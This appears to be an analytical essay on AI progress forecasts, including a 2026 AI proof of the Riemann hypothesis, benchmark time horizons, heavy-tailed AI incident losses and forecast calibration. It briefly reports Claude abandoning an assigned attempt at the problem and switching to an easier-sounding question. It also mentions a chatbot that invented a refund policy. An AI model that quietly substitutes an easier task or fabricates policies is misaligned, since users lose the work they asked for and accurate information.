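Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis moved quickly during the last year before the proof.

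| When | Forecaster | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Metaculus, 21 forecasters | December 2059 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | 2040s |
| October 2026 | Terence Tao, mathematician | 2050 |
| Mid-November 2026 | Metaculus | 2035 |

The first row comes from a question about all the remaining Millennium problems, so different people may have made that forecast and the later Metaculus ones. Häggström reports Tao's date, and Mowshowitz reports the July date. On Metaculus, the expected date moved about 24 years earlier in 12 months but was still nine years too late.

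The Metaculus dates lagged behind users' actual expectations because many users had not updated their forecasts, and such a lag matters more when news moves fast. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open problems, including one on a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's timeline of the work begins with an OpenAI result from that day and ends on 16 November, four days before the announcement. The public therefore had about six weeks to react to the clues, and nobody outside the company could have known in the final days that the proof was finished.

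Other public evidence had pointed the opposite way. Scientific American reported that when Anthropic staff had earlier told Claude to seriously try to solve the problem, it quickly gave up and turned to a similar-sounding question.

Claude also forecast its own success poorly. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which it gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within 40 days and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. At a constant rate, 0.05% per 40 days means a median wait of about 150 years. A constant rate that fits the Metaculus median of 2035 gives 0.8% for the same window, which Claude would also have called badly miscalibrated. Claude later said its biggest error was not treating the question as evidence, since people are more likely to ask about a breakthrough in the next 40 days if they have heard that one may already have happened.

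The outcome was settled unusually fast. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers.

The price of a bet that P versus NP, the best-known open question in computer science, would be resolved before 2028 then rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week on a real-money prediction market. Mowshowitz thinks the old price was too low and the new one an overreaction. Prices also implied a 16% chance of a verified answer within 37 days. If that rate continued until 2028, the total chance would be about 85%, far above the market's figure. Putting so much weight on the first few weeks makes sense only if traders suspected that somebody already had a proof.

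### Do the charts overstate real work?

Naam found that time horizons based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figures. He argues that the bigger error in 2026 was trusting the benchmarks.

The company data come mainly from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), with Google's figures taken from the document it released with Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI estimated how often agents completed tasks that its researchers had delegated to them, without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the success rates for tasks of two lengths, measured by how long a human would need. The last two rows of the table are a rough calculation from those rates, using the kind of curve METR fits and treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

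| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours is roughly a twelfth of the 27 hours METR measured on its new suite. It doubled about every five months, more slowly than METR's 3.6 months but faster than the long-run trend of seven months. The 80% horizon barely moved, which fits Naam's finding that it grew much more slowly than the forecasts from June to October. The 80% horizon is also less reliable than the 50% horizon, because it extrapolates to tasks about ten times shorter than those in the data.

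Both figures depend on which tasks researchers delegate, and OpenAI's mix of tasks changed during the year. Success rates would rise without any better model if researchers learned which jobs suit an agent, and would understate how much the models had improved if researchers gave agents harder jobs.

Naam also answers the objections that Epoch AI's capability index may be a poor basis for estimating time horizons, and that Anthropic, which publishes less of this data, may be far ahead. But a 33-fold gap between a suite of clean software tasks and everyday research is within the range one should expect between different kinds of work. According to METR (2026), horizons for computer tasks that rely on vision are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models see poorly. METR also says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly creates tasks that models can't yet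 do but may manage in one or two years. The gap is evidence against reading METR's chart as a forecast of unsupervised work in general, but much weaker evidence against forecasts of the chart itself.

METR's own study of Anthropic, published on 5 November, supports the other side. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. The study was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

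Assessments of *AI 2027* have therefore varied widely. Naam calculates that the 80% horizons it forecast were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes from METR's study that the speed-up of research is several months ahead of the scenario. The scenario had AI speeding up software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026, which is similar to METR's figure, though the two figures measure different things.

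Naam and Mowshowitz can both be right, because AI can speed up research a great deal without being reliable. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak. If four agents each have a 46% chance of completing a three-hour task, and their failures are independent, there is a 91% chance that at least one succeeds. The researcher still has to recognise which attempt worked, and OpenAI's staff complained about the agents' judgment and the amount of "AI slop" they produced.

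## How severe AI incidents are, and how the tail is estimated

A count of AI incidents gives little idea of how bad the worst could be. Engineers and insurers use past losses to estimate how bad floods, fires and cyberattacks could be, but their standard method needs losses measured in a unit such as dollars or deaths. Most public records of AI incidents only sort harm into categories, so researchers have either measured something related to harm or used the tail of a loss distribution from another field.

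### Fitting a tail to past losses

The standard method ignores ordinary losses and looks at how far the large ones go beyond a threshold. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, describe the theorem behind it, which dates from the 1970s. For a wide range of distributions, the excesses over a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The chance that a loss above the threshold exceeds it by more than y is then

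(1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

Here β sets the scale, and the shape parameter ξ determines how slowly the tail falls. If ξ is above 0, the tail is a power law with tail index 1/ξ, so the mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more. If ξ is 0, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/β). If ξ is negative, losses have a maximum.

The analyst works in five steps:

1. Choose a threshold. A low one lets ordinary losses distort the fit, and a high one leaves few losses to fit. For a related method, Chen and Wang suggest roughly the top 1% to 5%.
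2. Subtract the threshold from each loss above it, and find the ξ and β that make these excesses most probable.
3. Read off the tail index, 1/ξ, and its margin of error.
4. Fit an exponential and a log-normal to the same large losses, and compare how probable each one makes the data.
5. Repeat with other thresholds. If the tail is a power law, the index should stay about the same.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 recorded losses exceed $1 million, and the best fit has ξ = 0.8 and β = $1.2 million. The standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√50, or 0.25, so the 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 1.3. The table shows the effect of varying ξ across that interval while β stays fixed.

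| ξ | Tail index | Average excess over $1 million | Chance that a loss exceeds $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 | $1.7 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | $6 million | 1 in 3,800 |
| 1.3 | 0.77 | infinite | 1 in 730 |

A thousand measured losses, far more than anyone has for AI, would therefore leave open whether the mean is finite.

The fifth step matters because a log-normal can look like a power law at any single threshold. The Hill estimator, a common alternative to the generalised Pareto fit, divides each loss above the threshold by the threshold, averages the logarithms of these ratios and takes the reciprocal. For log-normal losses whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, it gives a tail index of about 1.2 for the top 5%, 1.5 for the top 1% and 1.8 for the top 0.1%. An analyst who looked only at the top 5% would wrongly conclude that the tail is close to having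 an infinite mean. Chen and Wang show that the estimate settles at about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta. For returns on AT&T stock, no range of thresholds gives a stable estimate.

### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, counts near harms as well as harms. The OECD's monitor uses language models to find incidents in the news and labels hazards separately. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats even a database that overcounts some incidents as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so many incidents go unreported.

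The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds severity ratings to the AI Incident Database's records. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed the tracker's June 2026 export of 1,498 incidents, each rated from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and ten have a rating of 5.

These ratings are ordinal, so a 5 is worse than a 4 by an unspecified amount. If each step up the scale doubled the loss, the ten worst incidents would together account for about a seventh as much loss as the 1,166 mild ones. If each step multiplied the loss by ten, they would account for 86 times as much. The ratings are consistent with both cases, so they can't support an estimate of the tail.

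Giudici and colleagues respect this limit by measuring how unevenly incidents spread across the ratings. Their index is 0.4619 when every incident has the same rating. Environmental harm ranks highest, at 0.4612, because nearly all its ratings are at the bottom of the scale. The highest-ranked categories are therefore the harms that recorded incidents rarely involve, although Giudici and colleagues suggest that these categories may deserve closer examination.

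*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 96% of incidents were rated negligible or minor, but that figure covers only 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles. Of these, 33 were rated negligible, 39 minor, 3 substantial and none severe. The ratings are for impact on national security, and neither the 2016 Tesla Autopilot death nor the 2018 Uber death was rated severe. One of the three substantial incidents was an allegation that Tesla had misrepresented its software.

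Abraham and colleagues gave the four categories weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50, which makes the total severity 180. Moving just the two fatal crashes to "severe" would raise the total to about 275, and they would account for more than a third of it. The percentage of mild incidents would barely change from 96%, so it gives almost no information about the tail.

Publicity also affects which incidents enter the record. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report every collision, so Abraham and colleagues could compare the official monthly counts with counts in the AI Incident Database, which is based on media reports. The correlation was 0.12, and allowing for reporting delays raised it only to 0.20. After Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023, its collisions fell to almost zero, but the database's count rose because the suspension made news.

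If worse incidents are more likely to make the news, the recorded tail will look heavier than the true one. For example, if the true tail index is 1.5 and the chance of a report is proportional to the square root of the harm, the recorded incidents will have a tail index of 1, which implies an infinite mean even though the true mean is finite. Estimating the tail only from incidents above the level of harm at which every incident gets reported would recover the right shape, but nobody knows where that level is for most kinds of AI harm.

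### News reports and model errors

Two measurements from 2026 come closer to fitting a tail for severity, but neither measures the harm incidents cause. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used software to sort 264,776 news reports into 54,386 clusters, each meant to be one incident. About 30% of the clusters contain a single report, the average cluster has 4.9 reports, and the largest has 151. A power law fitted to the upper end of the cluster sizes has an exponent of about 2.53.

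That exponent describes the distribution of news reports per incident. Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether it belongs to the probability density or to the tail probability. The tail index would be 1.53 in the first case and 2.53 in the second, and the variance would be finite only in the second. They also report no comparison with a log-normal or other alternative distribution.

The clustering rules may have shaped the tail as well. For each report, the software retrieved the 150 most similar reports in each of two searches, and the largest cluster has exactly 151 reports. A report also had to match every other report in a cluster to belong to it. A looser rule, which linked reports through chains of matches, produced one cluster of more than 260,000 reports.

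Estimating harm from news coverage requires a further assumption about how the two are related. If coverage grew in proportion to harm, a tail index of 1.53 for coverage would imply the same index for harm. If coverage grew only with the square root of harm, harm would have a tail index of 0.77 and an infinite mean. Coverage also depends on who was involved and what else was in the news that day.

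In a test for *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) put 10,000 questions to 21 open-weight models and had other language models grade the severity of error in each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident fabrication), in half-point steps. Of five candidate distributions, a stretched exponential fit best for 13 models, a truncated power law for 4, an exponential for 4 and a pure power law for none.

Because the scale stops at 4, Wang accepts that claims of a heavy tail in the usual sense "are not available". Wang uses "heavy-tailed" for a model whose errors become less frequent more slowly than an exponential up to the top of the scale. One version of that test counts a model as heavy-tailed whenever the best fit is not the exponential, which is too loose because a stretched exponential can also fall faster than an exponential.

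DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B were each wrong on 58.6% of questions, but their errors differed in severity. With each extra point of severity, errors became about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 13 times rarer for Ministral-14B.

Wang's results also depend on the choice of threshold. Among models of the standard "dense" design, larger ones had heavier tails when each model had its own cutoff, but lighter tails when every model had the same cutoff of 1.5. Wang tried to predict severe errors on hard questions from the errors on easy ones. The prediction was too low for 17 of the 21 models and too high for none, because hard questions raised the number of errors at every level of severity. Forecasts based on routine use could also be too low when people give AI systems harder work.

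Even a perfect version of this test would score the answer without measuring its consequences. A fabricated court ruling gets the same high score whether the user notices the fabrication or files the ruling with a judge.

### Cyber losses as a comparison

Other fields have measured losses in money, and many have found very heavy tails. Chen and Wang collect estimates of the tail index:

| Type of loss | Tail index |
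|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| Nuclear accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Banks' operational losses, by business line | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 |

Six of the eight operational-loss estimates were below 1, but only two were significantly below it.

Cyber losses are perhaps the closest comparison, since an AI agent can leak data or break a company's systems much as an attacker can. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) estimates a median loss of $108,000 and a mean of $16.8 million for events from 2008 to 2020. About 1.4% of losses exceeded $100 million and 0.17% exceeded $1 billion. A power law through those last two figures has a tail index of 0.92, which implies an infinite mean.

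A log-normal curve also fits the estimated mean, median, 90th percentile and 95th percentile. The logarithm of the loss has a standard deviation of 3.18, which gives a 1.6% chance of a loss above $100 million and a 0.20% chance of one above $1 billion. The chance of a loss above $100 billion is 1 in 40,000 under the power law and 1 in 130,000 under the log-normal. The two curves are hard to tell apart in the data, but the log-normal has a mean of $17 million, while the power law has an infinite mean.

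Estimates also vary within cyber risk. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found that some categories fit a distribution with an infinite mean, and that companies differed widely. Tails can also change quickly. According to *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019), the tail index for the number of records stolen in a hack fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015. In the later data, a log-normal and a power law with an upper limit fitted equally well. The number of accounts in the world sets such a limit, in the tens of billions.

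Cyber records are even less useful for estimating how often AI losses will happen. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) matches 10,036 of 10,037 public cyber incidents to kinds of loss that an AI agent could cause. The paper uses the match to check its list of loss types, and a smaller set of incidents with dollar figures to check the scale of losses. It deliberately does not use either to estimate claim rates for AI agents.

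### Borrowing a tail

One way to proceed without AI data is to start from a similar activity and add a small chance of something much worse. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, uses the example of a warehouse that replaces its existing picking process with AI-driven robots. Records from older machines supply a known distribution F for delays or losses. The distribution with AI is then

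(1 − ε)F + εG,

where G is a generalised Pareto distribution with a positive shape parameter ξ. With probability 1 − ε the outcome is an ordinary one, and with probability ε it comes from the heavy tail.

Both ε and ξ come from experts' judgment of how prone the AI system is to rare failures, and Perrier proposes revising them as data arrive. The modeller must also choose the scale of G.

The result depends heavily on those judgments, and few experts could defend choosing a ξ of 0.9 over 1, or the reverse. Suppose an ordinary loss averages 1, the chance of an extreme draw is 1 in 1,000, and G has a scale of 10. The extreme draws raise the average loss by about 2% if ξ is 0.5 and by about 10% if it is 0.9. They double the average if ξ is 0.99 and make it infinite if ξ is 1.

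Revising the parameters would be slow, because collecting 50 extreme draws, enough for the wide interval in the earlier example, would take about 50,000 tasks. The mixture is still useful for showing which assumptions would make a project unacceptable, and the modeller has to write those assumptions down to use it.

*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) also argues that estimates of AI catastrophes have to be calibrated from analogues such as cloud outages. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, is stricter and allows a tail figure only where a defensible loss distribution exists. Otherwise, evaluators describe a severe but plausible scenario and assess whether the organisation could withstand it. A scenario is the better choice for a company deciding how much damage it could survive, because it needs no probability, but an insurer needs at least a rough probability to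 set a price.

### The insurers' argument

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue that AI agents could become very hard to insure. They estimate that from 2023 to 2025 reported incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew about 350% a year, so incidents per use fell by about 80% over the period. But they think the worst incidents are becoming more severe. Their examples run from an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025 and 2026.

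Pooling many policies helps insurers less when losses are heavy-tailed. An insurer must hold enough money to survive a very bad year, and with thin tails the amount needed per policy falls quickly as the pool grows. With a power law, the amount needed per policy to cover the most extreme years changes roughly as n^(1/α − 1), where n is the number of independent policies and α is the tail exponent. The table compares a pool of 100 with a single policy.

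| Tail of losses | Money needed per policy, relative to one policy alone |
|---|---|
| Bell curve | 10% |
| α = 1.5 | 22% |
| α = 1.1 | 66% |
| α = 1 | 100% |
| α = 0.7 | 720% |

If α is below 1, each new policy makes the others more expensive to cover. The mathematics is sound, but Trout and colleagues claim only that the AI loss distribution "could become" heavy-tailed if little effort goes into controlling extreme risks. Their evidence is a short list of cases, several of them unresolved lawsuits. More incidents would also produce larger worst cases, even with no change in the tail. If the number of incidents quadruples in two years and α stays at 1.5, the largest will typically be about 2.5 times as large.

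The report's authors also have an interest in the conclusion. Four of them, including the lead author, work at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and others work for insurers such as QBE and Generali or for the broker Aon. Fear of extreme losses supports higher premiums, exclusions from existing policies and government backstops, all of which the report discusses. But the report mainly argues that insurers could offer billions in cover by 2030, and its authors include researchers from universities and AI companies.

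Policy limits weaken the argument against pooling. If each payout is capped, pooling works again once the pool is large enough relative to the cap, but customers or the public then bear any losses above the cap.

Shared failures may be a bigger problem for insurers than heavy tails in individual losses. Trout and colleagues report that three providers' models underlie more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could affect thousands of customers at once. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models how much capital a fleet of agents would need. A single agent needs $2,245. In a fleet of 256, each agent needs $153 if the agents are independent and $782 if they all share one base model. These are model outputs, but they show that pooling can fail badly even without an infinite mean.

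### Data that would narrow the estimate

Nobody can yet give a defensible tail index for harm from AI incidents. Heavy tails in neighbouring fields are a good reason to plan for an index near or below 1, but they don't establish that AI's index is that low. The mild ratings in incident databases are no evidence that it is higher.

A useful record would give harm in dollars, deaths, or injuries graded on a standard medical or road-safety scale. It would also compare the outcome with what would have happened without the AI system, as *R-BED* recommends, since human drivers and clerks cause losses too. Reporting would have to be compulsory above a stated level of harm. Investigators can learn how accidents happen from voluntary reports, but *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that NASA's collection of voluntary aviation reports cannot be used to estimate total frequency or a stable trend.

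Insurers could supply part of this from their own claims. Trout and colleagues cite a project in which American anaesthesiologists and malpractice insurers pooled closed claims. The files recorded outcomes, so the project could show that deaths and permanent brain damage fell from 56% of claims in the 1970s to 32% by the 1990s.

If the true ξ were 0.8, ruling out an infinite mean would take about 320 losses above the threshold, or some 6,500 measured incidents if the threshold is the 95th percentile. The MIT tracker has fewer than a quarter as many incidents, with ratings instead of losses. AI systems would also change while the data came in, so records would need the date, the system involved and the amount of use. Analysts could then test whether the tail had changed before pooling old and new incidents.

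## Telling bad luck from a bad model

If a forecaster correctly gives an event a 2% chance, the event still happens one time in fifty, and anyone who remembers only that one time will think the forecast was bad. What evidence would show that the 2% was wrong?

A single surprise is some evidence of a bad model, but how much depends on how common bad models are. Suppose 10% of the forecasters who give an event a 2% chance have a bad model, and their events really happen half the time, while the other forecasters' 2% is correct. When one of these events happens, there is a 74% chance that its forecaster had a bad model. If only 1% of the forecasters have a bad model, that chance is 20%. Nobody knows these shares for people who forecast AI, so other evidence is needed to tell bad luck from a bad model.

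### Several misses at once

Read as p-values (the chance of a result at least this extreme if the forecast is right), the superforecasters' probabilities for the four AI results in the 2022 tournament are 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. The statistician Ronald Fisher devised a way to combine p-values from independent questions. For four p-values whose product is P, with L = −ln P, the combined p-value is

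P(1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6).

For the superforecasters, P is 0.000031 and L is 10.4, which gives a combined p-value of 0.008. If their forecasts were right, results this surprising would happen less than one time in a hundred. For the domain experts, the combined p-value is 0.13, or about one time in eight.

Fisher's method needs independent questions, and these were not, since one fast year of AI progress raises scores in mathematics, general knowledge and reading together. Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, derive rules that hold however the questions are linked. One is to average the p-values and double the result. The doubling is needed because two questions could be linked so that whenever one p-value is below 10%, the other is 10% minus that value. Each p-value would be correct on its own, but their average would be 5% in a tenth of all cases, twice as often as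 it should be.

| Rule | Links between questions | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's method | None | 0.008 | 0.13 |
| Smallest p-value × 4 (Bonferroni) | Any | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Harmonic mean × 2.32 | Any | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Mean × 2 | Any | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Geometric mean × e | Any | 0.20 | 0.57 |

Each rule's guarantee holds only for people who choose the rule before seeing the results. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) warns that the harmonic mean needs a correction like the factor of 2.32 used here. Without that factor, the superforecasters' harmonic mean would be 0.055.

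The last four rules allow for the worst possible dependence between the results, so they probably overstate the role of luck. If the four results were completely dependent, they would count as one question, with a p-value between 2% and 20%. The superforecasters' AI forecasts therefore look doubtful, but the tournament does not prove them wrong.

The four AI questions were also among 38 that had resolved. With perfect forecasts on 38 independent questions, there is a 59% chance that at least one p-value is 2.3% or lower, and the four lowest would typically be around 3%, 5%, 8% and 10%. The AI results would therefore not stand out if someone had picked them as the four worst misses. But they were grouped by subject, so they need a smaller correction. The resolved questions covered about five subjects (AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture). If someone looked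 through all five and reported the worst, the correction is to multiply Fisher's p-value of 0.008 by five, which gives 0.04.

The Riemann hypothesis needs less of a correction because nobody had to search a list of open problems afterwards to find one that AI had solved early. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who called it "the single challenge most often named in advance as a warning sign".

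### Which side the misses fall on

Combined p-values do not distinguish a forecaster who leans one way from one whose ranges are too narrow, but a scorer can separate the two by converting each p-value into a position on a standard bell curve. A result at the forecaster's median scores 0, one with a p-value of 16% scores about 1, and one below the median scores below 0. If the forecasts are right, the scores average 0 and their squares average 1. If the forecaster leans one way, the average will be far from 0. If the ranges are too narrow, the average will be near 0, but the squares will average well above 1.

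The superforecasters' scores on the four AI results were 1.32, 1.46, 0.84 and 2.00, an average of 1.40. The scores are close together, which suggests the forecasts were biased in one direction, not that their ranges were too narrow. Well-calibrated forecasts would have a 0.25% chance of an average that high if the questions were independent, 4% if the correlation between any two were 0.5, and 8% if they were completely dependent. The experts' average was 0.75.

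In a single batch of questions, a permanent bias in the forecasts looks the same as one period of unusually fast progress. Only another batch can distinguish them. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) mentions that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Bad luck is not a plausible explanation for an error that lasted that long.

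Forecasts of AI revenue come closest to that pattern. AI Digest's readers forecast about half the actual figure for the end of 2025, and by July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had already passed the total that superforecasters expected for the end of 2026. These misses count separately because the first was public before most of 2026 had happened.

Forecasts of benchmark scores do not all err in the same direction. In the 2025 survey, four of the five benchmark forecasts were too low. If outcomes were equally likely to land on either side of the forecast, at least four would be too low 19% of the time. Two of the four were nearly exact, so counting only the direction of the errors overstates the pattern. Planned Obsolescence reports that Cotra's answers to the survey, registered on 13 December 2024, were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Cotra noted that this was the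 reverse of the conventional wisdom.

The tournament's forecasters overestimated progress in clean hydrogen and carbon capture, so a scorer who pooled all their technology questions would find both overestimates and underestimates. Pooling can hide a consistent bias within a subject. Allen and colleagues describe an artificial forecaster whose forecasts are randomly too high half the time and too low the other half. Every forecast is biased, but the biases cancel, so the forecaster passes a standard calibration check. A scorer should check each subject separately and choose the subjects in advance. A scorer who chooses them afterward can sort almost any set of misses into groups that each err in one direction.

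### A rival that was already on record

A low probability counts against a forecast only if some other forecast did better. The comparison uses a likelihood ratio:

odds on the rival afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability the rival gave the result ÷ probability the original forecast gave it).

The narrow and wide forecasts both had a median time horizon of 24 hours, but at 200 hours the wide forecast's density was 54 times the narrow one's. If someone gave the wide forecast a 10% chance of being the better model, a 200-hour result would raise that to 86%. From 1%, it would rise to 35%, and a second 200-hour result would take it to 97%. Each 24-hour result would halve the odds on the wide forecast, so about six would cancel one 200-hour result.

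When the original model has a thin tail, one surprise can be decisive. Under the earlier exponential distribution with a mean of 3, an outcome above 100 has a chance of 1 in 300 trillion. Under the Pareto with the same mean, the chance is 1 in 1,000. Even someone who had given the Pareto only a one-in-a-million chance of being right should then favour it by about 300,000 to 1. But the same outcome is only weak evidence about which heavy tail is right. It has a chance of 1 in 340 under the log-normal with the same mean, so it favours the log-normal over the Pareto by only about 3 to 1.

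The rival model has to be stated before the result. Someone could now propose a theory under which a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was certain to arrive in the week of 20 November 2026. A forecaster with a constant yearly chance and a median of 2035 gave that week a probability of about 0.15%, so the proof would favor the new theory by nearly 700 to 1. But the same person could have made up an equally good theory for any other week, and if belief is split among 700 such theories, one for each week, that advantage disappears. Surveys like the one in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* are useful partly because they record rival forecasts and when they were made.

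The tournament recorded a rival to the superforecasters' view, because its experts expected faster AI progress. If the four AI results were independent, multiplying each group's probabilities for them gives a ratio of 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. If the results were completely dependent, only one of the four ratios would count, and these range from about 2 to 4. The experts also overestimated clean hydrogen and carbon capture, so their lead on AI does not support a general rule that technology moves faster than superforecasters think. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no consistent link between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk, with all correlations close to zero. Doing better on the AI questions is therefore little evidence for anyone's forecast of a catastrophe.

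Several surprises in a row are stronger evidence of a bad model than one, if forecasters raise their expectations in between. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes two models far above expectations, Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2, as not much of an update by themselves, since some releases will be large jumps. Opus 4.6 then beat expectations again, even after the author had seen the earlier two. Suppose a release that far above forecast has a 20% chance on the old trend and a 50% chance on a faster one. One such release favours the faster trend by 2.5 to 1, and three favour it by about 16 to 1. This calculation would overstate the evidence if the forecaster had never updated, because the second and third releases would partly repeat the first surprise.

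Häggström discusses the suggestion that the Riemann hypothesis was simply easier to prove than people thought, which would leave beliefs about AI much as they were. Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk, accepted the point but replied that if the Riemann hypothesis was easier than expected, finding far more efficient AI algorithms might be too. We can't tell from the proof alone whether the problem was easier or the AI was stronger, because both explanations make the proof more probable than the old forecast did. Results on other problems can help distinguish the two. For example, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts in October covered so many open questions that it is hard to explain them all as problems that happened to be easy.

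### Trying the method on the past

Researchers can test a fixed forecasting method, such as extending a trend, by checking how well it would have done in earlier years. This is called hindcasting. Farmer and Lafond did it for the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer.

They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a steady amount each year plus a random shock, and that the shocks accumulate. To forecast τ years ahead, they extended the average of the last m yearly changes. The forecast can miss because new shocks arrive or because the average of the past changes was off. They derived the size of the misses to expect if the model is right. Measured in units of the typical yearly shock, the average squared miss is

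((m − 1)/(m − 3)) × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from new shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the trend. The fraction in front accounts for estimating the size of the shocks as well. Taking square roots gives the typical miss.

| Years ahead | Typical miss, 5 past changes | Typical miss, 16 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

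With five past changes, the misjudged trend is the larger source of error at any range beyond five years.

Farmer and Lafond then made forecasts from each past year for up to 20 years ahead, using only the five previous changes. This gave 6,391 forecasts with known outcomes. Because many of the forecasts overlapped and so were not independent, the researchers simulated many histories in which the model was true, forecast those the same way, and checked whether the real errors fell within the range of the simulated errors.

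The simplest version of Farmer and Lafond's model failed because the real squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted. A version in which each year's shock partly carries over into the next fitted well at nearly every forecast horizon, and the p-values for its error distribution were between 0.16 and 0.21. But Farmer and Lafond had chosen the amount of carry-over, 0.63, to match the errors. The average they estimated from the individual technologies was about 0.25, and a model with that value failed, with p-values from 0.001 to 0.011. They could not say whether the model was correctly specified.

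Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of heavy tails in the shocks. In their simulations, heavy-tailed shocks increased errors mostly at short range, so persistent shocks and misjudged trends better explained the large misses at long range. The errors also differed in direction from those in the AI record. At longer ranges, costs tended to fall more slowly than forecast, although this tendency was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead.

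They also found that faster-improving technologies had larger shocks. The typical shock was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, both in natural logarithms. AI time horizons that double every 210 days grow by 1.2 a year on that scale, which implies a typical shock of 0.94. A forecast one year ahead would then typically miss by a factor of about 2.8, while Cotra's January quantiles implied a typical miss by a factor of only 1.8. METR's November pace implied a horizon of 64 hours. Cotra's spread gave about a 5% chance of a horizon at least that long, and the spread borrowed from the technology data gives 17%. The comparison is weak because even DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the data, improved by only 0.84 a year, and a time horizon is not a cost. Still, it suggests that forecasts of AI time horizons should have wider ranges than Cotra gave.

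A hindcast can overstate a forecasting method's accuracy if it uses information from the future. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) applied the same procedure to forecasts based on how much of a product has been made, and assumed that future production was known. That is reasonable for testing the formula, but a real forecaster would have had to predict production too.

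### Was 11 September an outlier?

For a single extreme event, the equivalent test is to estimate how likely it was, given past records. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked whether the historical pattern could explain the attacks of 11 September 2001. The database they used records 2,749 deaths in New York from those attacks, and about 500 from the next deadliest of its 13,274 events.

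They removed the attacks from the data before fitting the model, so that the attacks could not influence it. Then they fitted a tail to the remaining events that killed at least ten people. A simplified version of their calculation uses the 994 such events and the best-fitting power law, which had a tail index of 1.4. The chance that any one of them would kill at least 2,749 people was therefore (2,749/10)^(−1.4), or about 1 in 2,600. With 994 events, the chance of at least one that large was 32%.

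The full method repeated the fit on 10,000 resampled versions of the data to allow for uncertainty, and tried three kinds of tail.

| Tail | Chance of at least one such event, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold of 10 deaths | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Power law, threshold estimated | 35% | 18% to 67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6% to 17% |

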